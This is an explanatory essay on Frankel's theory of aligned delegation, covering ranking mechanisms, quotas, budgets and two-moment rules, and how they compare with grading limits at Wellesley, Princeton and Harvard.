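Under the aligned delegation theorem, the school fixes the total amount of each grade and the teacher shares it out, by lottery if she likes. In practice no school would grade by lottery, but it doesn't need to if both the school and the teacher want better students to get higher grades. The school draws up a list of grades, one for each student, and the teacher ranks the students. The lowest-ranked student gets the lowest grade on the list, the next student gets the next lowest, and so on. Frankel calls this a *ranking mechanism*. His examples are a strict grading curve, where the top 10% get an A and the next 15% an A−, and a bonus scheme that pays $50,000 to the best employee in a group and $40,000 to the second best.

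### Why the teacher ranks honestly

This relies on *increasing differences*, Frankel's name for the supermodularity that Chakraborty and Harbaugh assumed. Raising a grade must be worth at least as much to the teacher when the student is strong as when he is weak. For a smooth utility function U, the condition is ∂²U/∂a∂θ ≥ 0.

The exchange argument also applies to a teacher who sees the whole class before she reports. If she has ranked a weaker student above a stronger one, swapping their grades cannot make her worse off, and a finite number of such swaps ranks the students in any class from strongest to weakest.

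With quadratic loss and a constant bias, a teacher who swaps two students' grades so that the stronger student gets the higher one gains 2(h − l)(θₛ − θ_w), where h and l are the higher and lower grades and θₛ and θ_w are the stronger and weaker performances. The bias cancels out. If her ideal grade is a multiple of the performance plus a constant, the gain is multiplied by the same factor. A teacher who wants to fail too many students and give too many A's therefore ranks the class as the school would.

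Once the order is settled, lotteries only add noise. In Frankel's example of two lotteries, one over the lower half of the scale and one over the upper half, the school's expected loss with quadratic loss and independent, uniform performances is 1/12 per student, no better than if it had ignored the teacher. If the school replaces the lotteries with fixed grades of 1/3 and 2/3, the teacher still reports the same order and the loss falls to 1/18. This replacement works in a class of any size, because for each rank some fixed grade is at least as good for the school as a lottery. If the set of agent types is also rich, the best ranking mechanism is max-min optimal.

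A quota is a ranking list with repeated entries. If a school can only pass or fail its students, its list for four students might read fail, fail, pass, pass. The teacher then doesn't need to say which of the two passing students is better.

### The best list

Under quadratic loss, the best grade for each rank is the average performance of the student who holds it. If performances are uniform between 0 and 1, the j-th lowest student gets j/(N + 1), which is also the value a listener would infer from an expert's ranking. This average can be derived by placing N + 1 points at random on a circle of circumference 1. Cutting the circle at one of them leaves the other N at random on an interval of length 1. By symmetry, the N + 1 gaps have the same average length, 1/(N + 1), so the j-th lowest point is at j/(N + 1) on average.

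The school's remaining error is the variation of each rank's performance around its average. For the j-th lowest student, the variance is

j(N + 1 − j) / ((N + 1)²(N + 2)).

Averaged over the ranks, the loss per student is 1/(6(N + 1)) and the share of the surplus is (N − 1)/(N + 1), the same as for a full ranking without commitment.

With four students, the list is 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the expected share of the surplus is 60%. Suppose the students' performances are 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. Three of the grades are off by 0.1 and one is right, so the total squared error is 0.03. If the school had given everyone 0.5, the total would have been 0.33. A lenient teacher with a bias of 0.3 would like to give 0.4, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.2, so she will think all four grades are too low. But swapping the grades of the two middle students would raise her loss by 0.04, and swapping those of the best and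 worst students would raise it by 0.96.

The list of grades happens to suit this class. If a stronger class had performances of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the students would get the same four grades, and the total squared error would be 0.30, the same as if everyone got 0.5. The teacher can see that the whole class is strong, but the rule doesn't let her raise the grades overall.

The school can get most of the benefit from a coarser ranking. Chakraborty and Harbaugh calculate that when an expert divides four cases into a top pair and a bottom pair, the expected values are 7/10 and 3/10. If the school gives those two grades, it gets 48% of the surplus, compared with 60% from the full ranking.

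When the students look alike in advance, the school needs commitment only to insist on a full ranking. Commitment matters more when the students differ. Chakraborty and Harbaugh note that if one student is already expected to be very good, a professor may be tempted to rank a less appreciated student above him, because a high rank helps the second student more. If the school fixes the list of grades in advance, the top-ranked student gets the same grade whoever he is, so the professor no longer has this temptation. A school that expects one student to do better than another should use that information to choose the grades on the list, but it doesn't need to reserve a grade for either of them.

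Frankel also mentions an older argument for paying by rank, which concerns the employer's honesty rather than the supervisor's. A firm that bases each bonus on its own private assessment can save money by reporting that everyone did badly. If it pays by rank, it pays the same total whatever it reports.

### Cases that arrive one at a time

Often the agent has to act before she has seen every case, so she cannot submit a ranking of them. A manager sets this year's investment without knowing next year's projects, and a supervisor may have to settle one employee's bonus before evaluating the next. The principal can still use a *sequential quota*, which gives the agent a list of N actions and has her cross each one off as she uses it.

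Increasing differences is no longer enough to keep the agent aligned, because she now has to compare a case she has seen with cases she has not. Frankel shows this in an example with two decisions, a state that is equally likely to be 0, 1/2 or 1, and a list that contains the actions 0 and 1. The table shows how much each party gains in a single decision when the action is 1 instead of 0.

| | State 0 | State 1/2 | State 1 | Average |
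|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal | −10 | −9 | 10 | −3 |
| Agent | −10 | 9 | 10 | 3 |

Both rows rise with the state, so both parties have increasing differences. If they saw the two states together, they would agree to use action 1 on the higher one. If they see the first state before the second is known, they still agree on what to do when it is 0 or 1, but they disagree when it is 1/2. The principal would lose 9 by using action 1 now and only 3, on average, by saving it for the unknown second state, so he wants to save it. The agent would gain 9 now and only 3, on average, later, so she uses it at once. Her choice lowers the principal's payoff by 6 on average.

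To restore agreement, Frankel assumes that both utility functions have the form

U(a|θ) = −(c(a) − θ)²,

where c can be any continuous function that never falls as the action rises. The ordinary constant bias is the case c(a) = a − b, but other choices of c can produce any ideal action that increases with the state. What matters is that the loss is quadratic in the *state*. Multiply out the square and take the average over an unknown θ, and the result is

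−c(a)² + 2c(a)E[θ] − E[θ²].

The last term does not involve the action, so when choosing actions, an unseen case can be treated as one whose state is known to equal the average. The principal and every agent with these preferences rank the unseen case in the same place. In the table, a straight line from −10 to 10 would pass through 0 in the middle column, but the principal's −9 is below it and the agent's 9 is above it.

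The set of all utility functions of this form is rich, so the best sequential quota is max-min optimal. Agents who share the principal's aims but have private costs also remain aligned when the cases come one by one. The argument requires the agent to know at least as much as the principal about future cases. If a manager is convinced that next year's projects will be excellent, she will save the large investments for them, even if she has no bias.

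### Solving for the quota

The principal finds the best list of actions by working backward from the last case. Suppose there are two cases, with independent states distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, and the principal has quadratic loss. The agent must use the remaining action in the second case, whose state is 1/2 on average. She therefore uses the lower action in the first case if its state is below 1/2, and the higher action otherwise. Half the time, the lower action goes to the first case, where the average state is then 1/4. Otherwise it goes to the second case, where the average state is 1/2. The best lower action is the average of these, 3/8, and by symmetry the best higher action is 5/8. The principal gets 18.75% of the surplus, compared with 33% if the agent sees both cases at once.

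All of the gain comes from the first case, where the expected loss falls from 0.083 to 0.036. In the second case it rises to 0.099, because the action is either 3/8 or 5/8 and depends only on what happened in the first. Letting the agent choose between 1/4 and 3/4 in the first case and always taking 1/2 in the second would double the principal's share to 37.5% if the agent were honest. But a sufficiently lenient agent would choose 3/4 every time, leaving the principal worse off than if he had ignored her. To give the agent a reason for restraint, the rule has to make the second action depend on the first, even though this increases the loss in the second case. An employee whose bonus is decided last may find this unfair, since the bonus depends on earlier decisions rather than on the employee's own work.

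With three cases, the agent knows that the two actions left after the first decision will go to cases with average states of 3/8 and 5/8. She therefore uses the lowest action if the first state is below 3/8, the middle one if it is between 3/8 and 5/8, and the highest if it is above 5/8. The lowest action goes to the first case with probability 3/8, at an average state of 3/16. Otherwise it goes to one of the later cases, at an average state of 3/8. This gives

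(3/8)(3/16) + (5/8)(3/8) = 39/128, or about 0.305.

The other two actions are 1/2 and 89/128, and the share of the surplus is 30.5%, compared with 50% when the agent sees all three cases at once. Frankel calculates the figures only up to three cases, but the same steps give them for longer lists.

| Cases | Share of surplus, all seen at once | Share of surplus, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 19% |
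| 3 | 50% | 31% |
| 4 | 60% | 39% |
| 5 | 67% | 45% |
| 10 | 82% | 62% |

The principal gets only a slightly larger share of the surplus from ten cases that arrive one at a time than from four that the agent can compare directly. A firm that can wait until the end of the year to award bonuses therefore has good reason to do so.

### Decisions of unequal importance

A simple list fails if some decisions matter more than others. Suppose a manager with quadratic loss and a constant bias has two projects, the first twice as important as the second to both her and the firm. She must give one project the action 1 and the other the action 0. If her bias is above 3/2, she gives the 1 to the first project whatever she knows about the two, because a high action is worth twice as much to her there.

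Frankel's solution uses three actions: low, medium and high. If the manager reports that the first project is the worse one, a coin toss decides whether it gets low or medium, and the second project gets high. If she reports that the first project is the better one, the coin toss is between medium and high, and the second project gets low. Count each action by the importance of the decision it goes to. The first project counts double, so half a chance of an action there counts as one full unit. Either report then uses exactly one unit of each action, and the manager cannot get more of the actions she likes by misreporting. Reporting that the first project is better changes her payoff by

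[U(high|θ₁) − U(low|θ₁)] − [U(high|θ₂) − U(low|θ₂)],

which by increasing differences is at least zero if the first project really is better and at most zero if it is worse.

With uniform states and quadratic loss, the best three actions are 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3. The firm then gets 22% of the surplus, down from 33% for two equally important projects. The rule also quickly becomes complicated, because each project's lottery starts at a point on the scale of actions that depends on the combined importance of the projects ranked below it. This total can differ for every group of projects, so N decisions can require 2^N − 1 different actions, which is seven for three projects and 1,023 for ten.

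A firm is unlikely to choose its investments by lottery. It could more simply sort the projects into groups of similar importance and have the manager rank each group separately. With three large projects and three small ones, the firm would get half of the surplus in each group without any lotteries. Chakraborty and Harbaugh suggest the same approach for a professor who is known to favour one type of student, since her rankings within each type are still credible. However, separate rankings leave out comparisons between groups, so another rule may do better in the worst case.

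Decisions can also differ in importance because some come later. *Discounted quotas* (Frankel, 2016) extends the idea to agents and principals who care less about the future, including cases where the decisions never end. A *discounted quota* fixes the expected number of times the agent uses each action, with later uses counting for less. If next year matters 10% less than this year, a large investment now uses one unit of the allowance, and the same investment next year uses 0.9.

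### What happens as the cases accumulate

Frankel shows that the principal's share of the surplus approaches 100% as the number of cases grows, whether the agent sees them together or one at a time. His proof uses a crude rule, in which the school fixes the number of each grade in proportion to how often it expects that grade to be the right one. Under this rule, a teacher could divide the possible performances into narrow bands and give each student a grade suited to his band until the grades for some band run out. By the law of large numbers, the performances in a large class will nearly match the school's expectations, so she can grade almost every student this way before that happens. The school would then be close to its ideal. The actual teacher may do something else, but under an aligned rule her best strategy is also the best one for the school, so the school does at least as well.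 The best rule does at least as well as the crude one.

All agent types play the same way, so the same number of cases is enough for all of them, and the set of types does not need to be rich.

The result requires independent cases from a distribution that the principal knows. If half of the variance in performance comes from something the whole class shares, a ranking cannot secure more than half of the surplus, however many students there are. If some decisions matter more than others, even the largest share of the total weight must shrink toward zero as the number of decisions grows. Discounting at a constant rate breaks this condition. If each decision counts for 10% less than the one before, the first always keeps at least a tenth of the total weight.

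Ball and Kattwinkel apply their error bounds to a doctor who must choose one of three medicines for each patient. With 200 patients and a quota based on the true frequencies, on average at most 10% of patients will get the wrong medicine. If the quota for one medicine is one percentage point too low and the number of patients is very large, the share who get the wrong medicine stays below 2%. They also cite a model by Yingni Guo and Johannes Hörner in which an agent repeatedly asks for a good, and the agent's need for it tends to persist from one period to the next. A discounted quota does not maximise welfare in that model.

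## Budgets and limits on the spread of actions

A ranking list fixes every grade in advance, and the teacher decides only who gets which. If two students are nearly equal and a third is far behind, she cannot show it. The school has to accept this if she might have almost any preferences about grades, but it may know more about her preferences. Suppose it knows that each teacher has a constant bias, meaning that she wants every grade to differ from the one the school wants by the same amount and in the same direction. It does not know the amount or the direction.

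The school can then use a *budget*, which fixes only the sum of the grades, and so their average. Frankel's examples are a teacher who may give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0, and a supervisor who divides a $150,000 bonus pool among her employees as she sees fit.

### Why fixing the sum is enough

A teacher with a constant bias b has the school's own utility plus 2ba, apart from terms she cannot affect. Over a whole class she therefore maximises

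−Σ(aᵢ − θᵢ)² + 2bΣaᵢ.

The first sum is the school's payoff. The second depends only on the total of the grades, so once the school fixes that total, the teacher can raise her own payoff only by raising the school's. This holds for every b, even if she grades the students one at a time.

A budget is also max-min optimal if the bias could be arbitrarily large. The proof is the same as for the main theorem, but uses the total of the grades instead of the full mix. Under any other rule, a teacher with a very large bias picks the highest total the rule allows (or the lowest, if b is negative), whatever the class is like, so the school may as well fix the total itself.

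This argument depends on the bias being potentially unlimited. A school that could rule out large biases might do better by allowing some flexibility in the total. If the school knows the bias exactly, a one-sided limit can be best, such as the cap on the weighted average of the actions in *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (Frankel, 2016).

In the earlier class of two, the looser rule allowed two 1/2s or a 1 and a 0. This was in effect a budget of 1, because a teacher with a constant bias would choose the same grades if she could give any two that add up to 1.

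### How the teacher uses the budget

If one student's grade is further above his performance than another's, the teacher can move a little from the first grade to the second and reduce the total squared error. She stops when every grade is off by the same amount. With uniform performances between 0 and 1, the best average grade is 1/2, so

aᵢ = θᵢ + (1/2 − θ̄),

where θ̄ is the average performance in the class. The school's loss per student is (1/2 − θ̄)². Its expected value is the variance of an average of N independent performances, 1/(12N), and the share of the surplus is (N − 1)/N.

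The four students in the earlier example, with performances of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, have a total of 2.1. The budget is 2, so each student gets his performance minus 0.025. The total squared error is 0.0025, compared with 0.03 under the ranking list. A lenient teacher with a bias of 0.3 wants to give grades totaling 3.3. She has to take away 1.3 and does so evenly, so she gives the same four grades.

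A budget doesn't help the school to recognise a strong class. If the performances are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, every student's grade is 0.25 too low and the total squared error is 0.25, only slightly better than the 0.30 from the ranking list. If any two students' performances have correlation ρ, the share of the surplus falls to (1 − ρ)(N − 1)/N.

To set the budget, the school needs to know only the overall average performance, whereas the ranking list requires the average performance at every rank. An error of 0.1 in the overall average adds only 0.01 to the expected loss per student. The share (N − 1)/N also holds for any distribution of independent performances, because the variance of their average is 1/N of the variance of a single performance.

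These figures assume that the grading scale is long enough. In one of Frankel's examples, one student out of four deserves a 1 and the others deserve 0. The teacher and the school would both like to give the first student 5/4 and the others 1/4 each. If the scale stops at 1, the teacher gives the first student 1 and the others 1/3 each, and the total squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The school would still choose the same grades as the teacher under these limits. If the scale has gaps, as letter grades do, the teacher may need lotteries between neighbouring grades to meet the budget exactly.

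Budgets work well when decisions differ in importance, a case in which the ranking mechanism needs lotteries. The firm fixes the sum of the actions, weighted by importance. If the first of two projects counts double, the manager must lower the action on the second by 0.2 to raise the action on the first by 0.1. With independent, uniform states, the firm gets 44% of the surplus, twice as much as under the best ranking rule with lotteries.

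### One case at a time

When cases arrive in sequence, the agent must commit part of the budget before she knows what later cases will need. Suppose a teacher meets the same four students in order, from the weakest to the strongest. The first deserves 0.1, and she expects the other three to deserve 0.5 each, so her budget of 2 is 0.4 more than she expects to need. She spreads the extra 0.4 evenly over the four students and gives the first one 0.2. By the same reasoning, the next two get 0.6 and 0.65. That leaves 0.55 for the last student, who deserves 0.9.

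In general, each case turns out higher or lower than expected, and the agent spreads the surprise evenly over that case and the ones still to come. If v is the variance of a single state, a surprise spread over m cases adds v/m² to the expected loss in each of them, or v/m in total. The first of N surprises therefore costs v/N, while the last costs the full v because there is nothing left to share it with. Adding them up gives a share of the surplus of

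1 − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N)/N.

This is 25% for two cases and 38.9% for three, the two figures Frankel reports. The table compares budgets with the ranking lists and quotas for uniform states, assuming a long enough scale.

| Cases | Budget, all seen at once | Ranking, all seen at once | Budget, one at a time | Quota, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 33% | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 67% | 50% | 39% | 31% |
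| 4 | 75% | 60% | 48% | 39% |
| 5 | 80% | 67% | 54% | 45% |
| 10 | 90% | 82% | 71% | 62% |

When the agent sees all the cases at once, a budget for N cases is as good as a ranking of 2N − 1 cases. For example, a budget for four cases is as good as a ranking of seven.

### When the bias takes another form

All of this depends on the bias being constant. Suppose instead that the teacher dislikes distinguishing between students and wants to give everyone the same grade. In the class of four, she can meet the budget of 2 by giving each student 0.5. The total squared error is then 0.33, the same as if the school had never asked her. Under the ranking list, she would have had to give 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and she would have put them in the right order as long as she preferred higher grades to go to better students.

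A teacher who prefers extremes does more damage. On a scale from 0 to 1, she can give two students a 1 and two a 0, which also add up to 2. Even if she gives the 1s to the right two students, the school's expected loss for the class is 0.53, compared with 0.33 if it ignores her.

The school therefore has to weigh what a budget adds against the chance that it has misjudged its teachers. With four students, a budget secures 75% of the surplus from teachers with a constant bias and nothing from those who grade everyone alike, while a ranking secures 60% from both. The budget is better on average only if fewer than one teacher in five grades everyone alike. With N students, the threshold is one teacher in N + 1, or about 3% for a class of thirty. A ranking already captures most of the surplus in large classes, so there is little reason to risk using a budget.

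Alonso and colleagues assume that the principal is even less certain of the agent's preferences and knows only her favourite actions. If a teacher's favourite grades add up to 2.6 and the school insists on 2, she might choose any set of grades that adds up to 2, including the one that is worst for the school. They prove that a rule as narrow as a fixed sum is then no better than ignoring the agent. The same is true of a ranking list, since all the outcomes it allows also have the same sum. The agents in their model may trade off one student's grade against another's in ways that Frankel excludes, for example by favouring a particular student.

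### Fixing the spread as well

The school can guard against teachers who compress or stretch the grades without imposing a full ranking. Let the teacher's ideal grade be rθ + b, where r > 0 measures how strongly she responds to performance. If r is 1, the bias is constant. A teacher with r = 1/2 wants half as much difference between students' grades as the school does, and one with r = 2 wants twice as much.

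Under a budget, such a teacher gives each student 1/2 + r(θᵢ − θ̄), and the school's share of the surplus is

r(2 − r)(N − 1)/N.

For four students and r = 1/2, the share is 56%, slightly less than the school would get from a ranking. The share falls to zero as r approaches 0 or 2, and is negative above 2. With four students, a budget does better than a ranking only if r is between about 0.55 and 1.45.

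The remedy comes from multiplying out the teacher's utility. For the whole class it is

2rΣaᵢθᵢ + 2bΣaᵢ − Σaᵢ² − (terms that do not involve the grades).

If the school fixes both the sum of the grades and the sum of their squares, the teacher can affect only the first term. Since r is positive, she makes Σaᵢθᵢ as large as possible, whatever r and b are, and the school would do the same. Frankel calls this rule, which is equivalent to fixing the mean and variance of the grades, a *two-moment mechanism*.

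The sum Σaᵢθᵢ is largest when grades rise in a straight line with performance. The teacher therefore rescales performances to a set mean and standard deviation, as an examiner does when standardizing raw marks. For four uniformly distributed performances, the school's best choice is a sum of 2 and a sum of squares of about 1.22. Students with performances of 0.1, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9 then get grades of roughly 0.15, 0.48, 0.56 and 0.81. The total squared error is 0.012, between the 0.0025 from the budget and the 0.03 from the ranking. Four grades of 0.5 would break the rule because their squares sum to only 1.

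With two students, the two sums determine both grades, so the rule is equivalent to a ranking and secures a third of the surplus. With three students, it secures 55%, compared with 50% from a ranking. In large classes, the school's loss is about 1.2 times the loss from a budget with constant-bias teachers, while the loss from a ranking is nearly twice as large. The extra protection therefore adds fairly little to the school's loss.

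Frankel shows that the two-moment mechanism is max-min optimal by considering teachers for whom b is very large and r is close to zero. Such a teacher first pushes the sum of the grades as far as she can in the direction she prefers, then makes the sum of squares as small as possible, and only then considers what she knows about the students. If the school left her free to choose either sum, she would choose it without using any of that information.

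The mechanism also works when cases arrive one at a time, but it leaves the agent less and less freedom. When two cases remain, what is left of the two sums normally determines the last two actions, and she chooses only which action to take in which case. She may also have to use lotteries to meet both sums exactly.

### Fixing the disputed totals

Budgets and two-moment mechanisms are examples of a general principle: the school should fix exactly those totals on which the possible teachers disagree, and leave everything else to them. Suppose that the agent's utility is

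U_A(a|θ) = U_P(a|θ) + λ₁s₁(a) + … + λ_J s_J(a),

where the principal knows the functions s₁ to s_J but not the constants in front of them, which could be any size and have either sign. Frankel shows that the best rule fixes the expected total of each function over all the decisions. The constants then have no influence on the agent's choices.

The functions can describe specific disagreements. If teachers share the school's standards but differ in how much they mind failing a student, the school should fix the number of fails and let them choose the other grades freely. A limit on the class average would be harmful because it would stop teachers from giving a strong class the high grades that they and the school both think it deserves.

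If the disagreement could be any polynomial of degree J in the grade, the school has to fix the sum of the grades, the sum of their squares, and so on up to the J-th power. If it fixes only the first two, a teacher who likes to single out one star can still do so. In the class of four, she could give one student 0.91 and the others about 0.36 each, with the same mean and variance as before. Fixing the sum of cubes as well would prevent this. With four students, the first four of these sums determine the whole list of grades, so the teacher can only rank the students. Each further restriction protects the school against more kinds of teacher but makes less use of what the well-behaved ones know. The school's share of the surplus falls from 75% when it fixes the sum alone to 67% when it also fixes the sum of squares, and to 60% when it fixes the whole list.

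## Grading limits and forced distributions in practice

Wellesley, Princeton and Harvard have all adopted grading rules that resemble budgets, quotas or rankings. Frankel's theory predicts that instructors under such a rule will still give the better grades to the better students. A fixed limit will sometimes suit a class badly, and the theory includes this in the expected loss. The theory takes students' performance as given, so it leaves out how they react to the rule.

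### Wellesley's ceiling on average grades

In autumn 2004, Wellesley, a women's college, introduced a rule that the average grade in introductory and intermediate courses with at least ten students should not exceed 3.33, or a B+. This works like a budget, except that it sets only a maximum and so restrains only lenient instructors. Instructors who thought a class was exceptionally good could exceed the maximum by sending the administration a written explanation. In Frankel's model, a very lenient instructor would do this for every class. Wellesley had some protection against this, because the administration could impose penalties and departments saw one another's average grades.

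Butcher, McEwan and Weerapana (2014), in *The Effects of an Anti-Grade-Inflation Policy at Wellesley College*, used about 104,000 grades from 1998 to 2008 to compare changes in the departments that had to grade more strictly with changes in economics and most of the sciences, where averages were already below the ceiling. Grades in those departments fell by 0.17 points relative to economics and the sciences, about a sixth of a letter grade. Straight A's had made up 29% of their grades, and this share fell by 14 percentage points.

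Under a budget, an instructor can offset extra A's by giving other students very low grades. Butcher and colleagues found no sign of this. Grades of C− or below did not become more common, and most of the lost A's and A−'s became grades in the B range.

Some students lost much more than others. The average loss was 0.33 points for students with the lowest scores on a quantitative reasoning test, 0.36 for Black students and 0.08 for Latina students. Even an instructor who is equally lenient to everyone can produce uneven losses, because the scale stops at 4.0. Suppose three students deserve 2.7, 3.3 and 3.9, and the instructor wants to add 0.7 to each grade. Without a limit, she gives 3.4, 4.0 and 4.0. If the average must be 3.33, she gives 2.73, 3.33 and 3.93. The two weaker students each lose 0.67 points, while the best loses only 0.07.

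Butcher and colleagues similarly suggest that the ceiling exposed differences that high grades had hidden. They add that pressure over grades may have made some students perform worse. Their results are consistent with honest sorting, but they cannot rule out favouritism because they had no independent measure of the students' work.

### Princeton's 35% guideline

Princeton adopted a quota in April 2004. A-range grades (A+, A and A−) were to make up less than 35% of the grades in each department's undergraduate courses, and the university judged departments on their three-year averages, according to Princeton University's *Committee issues statement on grading results for 2006-07* (2007). The original proposal called this figure a limit, but the faculty changed the word to "expectation", according to the blog post *Grade Deflation at Princeton* (2025).

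Pooling many courses helps because a large group is less likely to have an unusual share of students who deserve an A. If 35% of students deserve one, independently of one another, the share has a standard deviation of 14 percentage points in a class of 11 and 1.5 points in a group of 1,000. But in Frankel's model, an instructor has to take each extra A from another of her own students, whereas at Princeton an extra A mostly used up her colleagues' allowance. Harvard College's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), by the committee that later designed Harvard's rule, makes a similar criticism when it argues that responsibility for meeting Princeton's target became diffuse.

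Some instructors applied the target to their own classes anyway. In *Grade Deflation at Princeton*, a student recalls a professor announcing that only 3 of 11 students would get A's, the most that 35% allows. The target also affected departments unequally, because those with large introductory courses could meet it by giving fewer A's there, while the others had to cut A's in their advanced courses.

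The share of A-range grades fell from 47.9% in 2002–03 to 46.0% in 2003–04, before the policy took effect, and to 40.9% in 2004–05. It was 39.7% in 2008–09, still above the target, then began to rise as monitoring grew lax. A review committee suggested that conversations about grading between the dean and the departments caused the early fall, and that such conversations might work as well as numerical targets.

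Princeton's faculty dropped the targets in October 2014. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) gives the committee's main reasons: people too often mistook the targets for quotas, and students felt they were competing for a limited supply of A's. The committee found no measurable harm to students' prospects in employment or further study. The one exception, Princeton Alumni Weekly reported, was students training as military officers, whose first postings depended on their grade averages. Rival universities were also using the policy to recruit against Princeton. Among the faculty, 47% favoured the policy and 37% opposed it.

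At Princeton, 66.7% of course grades were in the A range by 2024–25 (*Undergraduate Grading Report for AY 2024-2025*). Clarence Rowley, who chaired the review, told Cipriano that the committee may have been "overly optimistic" in leaving the matter to departments (*A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight*, 2026). Grades also rose at universities that never had a target, so the repeal may account for only part of the increase.

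### Harvard's cap on A grades

In May 2026, Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) voted by 458 to 201 to limit A's in undergraduate courses from autumn 2027, as Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes* reports. An instructor will be able to give A's to up to 20% of the students in a course, plus four more. The cap doesn't cover A−'s or lower grades. Yale was debating its own cap in November 2026, according to The College Fix's *Yale proposal to cap A grades could pit students against each other* (2026).

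Rinard (2026), a professor, points out in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that the share of A's in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30% in 2015–16 to 66% ten years later. Across the college, A's fell from 60% to 53% of grades in a single semester after instructors were urged to grade more strictly. But the committee behind the cap doubted that such appeals would work for long, since students could avoid the instructors who graded more strictly.

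Capping only A's makes sense if instructors share the college's standards except on how many A's to give. The cap does little to restrain an instructor who is lenient with every grade, because she can give everyone else an A−. Harvard College accepts this and presents the cap as the least restrictive rule that could solve the problem.

The four extra A's are meant for small courses, which often attract advanced and highly motivated students. They also allow for chance variation in how many students deserve an A. If 20% of students deserve one, a course of 25 will have five such students on average and more than nine less than 2% of the time. The cap for that course is nine, so it will rarely deny an A to a student who deserves one. However, a lenient instructor will give all nine A's every year, usually about four too many. Every student in a course of five or fewer can receive an A. Harvard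 College's *A Proposal for Updating Grading Policies: Key Points for Deliberation* (2026) expects about 35% of grades across the college to be A's.

Allowing for chance does not help a course that attracts exceptional students every year. The student editorial board of The Harvard Crimson objects in *Where the Grade Cap Falls Flat* (2026) that a common standard does not require a common distribution of grades, and gives the advanced course Mathematics 55 as an example. Frankel's theory supports this objection, since it implies that a principal who expects a strong class should give it a more generous quota. The committee's first proposal would have let two courses on similar material share their allotment of A's, so that students would not be penalized for choosing the harder one. The revised motion in Harvard College's *Revisions to Proposal for Updating Grading Policies* (2026) has no such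 provision.

*As the Grade Cap Looms* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) describes how some instructors are preparing for the cap in theatre, dance and media courses, where 91% of undergraduates recently got A's. Peter Simpson, who teaches physical theatre, now gives more weight to written assignments, attendance and punctuality, so that students can see why they got a B. He worries about having to give his best student a B while someone less creative does well on the more concrete criteria. In Frankel's model, the teacher never has to justify her ranking. A teacher who does have to may rank students by what she can defend instead of by what she and the college value most.

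Courses can opt out of the cap by grading students only as satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The committee rejected an opt-out that would have kept letter grades, because students would have sought out uncapped courses and pressed instructors to offer more of them. The faculty voted down a proposal to add a higher satisfactory grade.

### Harvard's percentile ranks

In a separate vote, the faculty adopted a rule closer to Frankel's ranking mechanism. For honours and prizes, Harvard will replace grade averages with each student's average percentile rank. In a course with n students, the student ranked r-th from the bottom gets (r − 1)/(n − 1), and students with the same grade each get the average of their ranks. Instructors can choose to submit a finer ranking or scores along with the letter grades.

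The percentile ranks in a course always average 1/2, so an instructor cannot inflate them. She can still compress them by giving everyone the same grade. With two students, the ranks are either 1 and 0 or both 1/2, which are the same results the looser rule allowed in the earlier class of two. Harvard could prevent ties by requiring a full ranking.

Percentile ranks also exaggerate differences in very small courses. If three students are drawn from a population with uniformly distributed performance, the best grades for them are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, but their percentile ranks are 0, 0.5 and 1. A principal who used these ranks as grades would do no better than by ignoring the instructor. With five students, he would get 50% of the surplus instead of the 67% from the best list. With ten, he would get 78% instead of 82%. Averaging a student's ranks over many courses removes some of the error.

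### How students and employees respond

At Wellesley, enrolment in introductory and intermediate courses fell by nearly a fifth in the departments that had to lower their grades, relative to the other departments, and the number of students majoring in the affected departments fell by about 30%. Enrolment in advanced courses, which the ceiling did not cover, showed no such change. The share of students who "strongly recommended" their professor in the affected departments, previously 61%, also fell by five percentage points.

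These reactions help to explain why instructors are lenient. An instructor whose career depends on enrolment and ratings has a private reason to avoid giving low grades, even if she shares the college's standards. A grading limit on every course could weaken that reason, since students would gain less by avoiding her. Frankel's theory takes the agent's preferences as fixed, so it leaves out this possible benefit.

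A limit on ratings can also change how hard people work. *Performance Appraisals and the Impact of Forced Distribution* (Berger, Harbring and Sliwka, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment in which supervisors rated workers on a real task, and the ratings determined the workers' bonuses. Some supervisors could give any ratings they liked, while others had to differentiate their ratings, which is a form of quota. Workers produced about 6% to 12% more under the forced distribution. The effect was less clear when participants had already experienced free ratings, and the forced distribution did harm when workers could easily sabotage each other.

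The experiment measured output, and higher output does not show that supervisors ranked the workers correctly. The experiment is also a narrow basis for advice to employers, since Loberg, Nüesch and Foege (2021) knew of no other study that compared forced distributions with ratings that supervisors chose freely. In other experiments, the researchers set the differences in ratings or pay.

Princeton's review committee heard complaints about similar behaviour among students. Rowley told the public broadcaster WHYY that students were "intentionally not helping each other" for fear of losing an A (*Princeton nixes suggested limit on 'A' grades*). The committee had no hard evidence that the policy itself had increased anxiety, although students often said it had.

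Harvard's students have similar fears. Nearly 85% of the roughly 800 undergraduates who answered a survey in February 2026 opposed the proposed cap (WTOP, 2026). The percentile ranks may give them more reason to compete than the cap does, especially in small courses. A student overtaken by one classmate loses 11 percentile points in a class of ten but only one in a class of a hundred. Refusing to help classmates can also hurt the student who refuses. Yu (2026), in *Fewer A's Shouldn't Mean Fewer Friends*, points out that the problem sets in many Harvard courses are nearly impossible to do alone.

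## How the best rule depends on what the principal knows

The aligned delegation theorem assumes that the principal knows how often each state occurs but not which way the agent is biased. Wellesley, Princeton and Harvard, by contrast, limited grades because they thought their instructors were too lenient. A principal who knows both the bias and how often each state occurs can often secure more of the surplus. One who knows only the bias needs a different kind of rule, and may have no reason to link decisions.

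### Separate caps or a budget

In the standard example, with uniform states, quadratic loss and a constant upward bias b, a school that knows b can cap every grade at 1 − b. This secures a share of 1 − 12b² + 16b³ of the surplus, however many students there are. A school that does not know b can fix the sum of the grades and secure (N − 1)/N, however large b is. Frankel does not compare the two rules in this way, but setting one formula against the other shows that the budget does at least as well when

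N ≥ 1/(12b² − 16b³).

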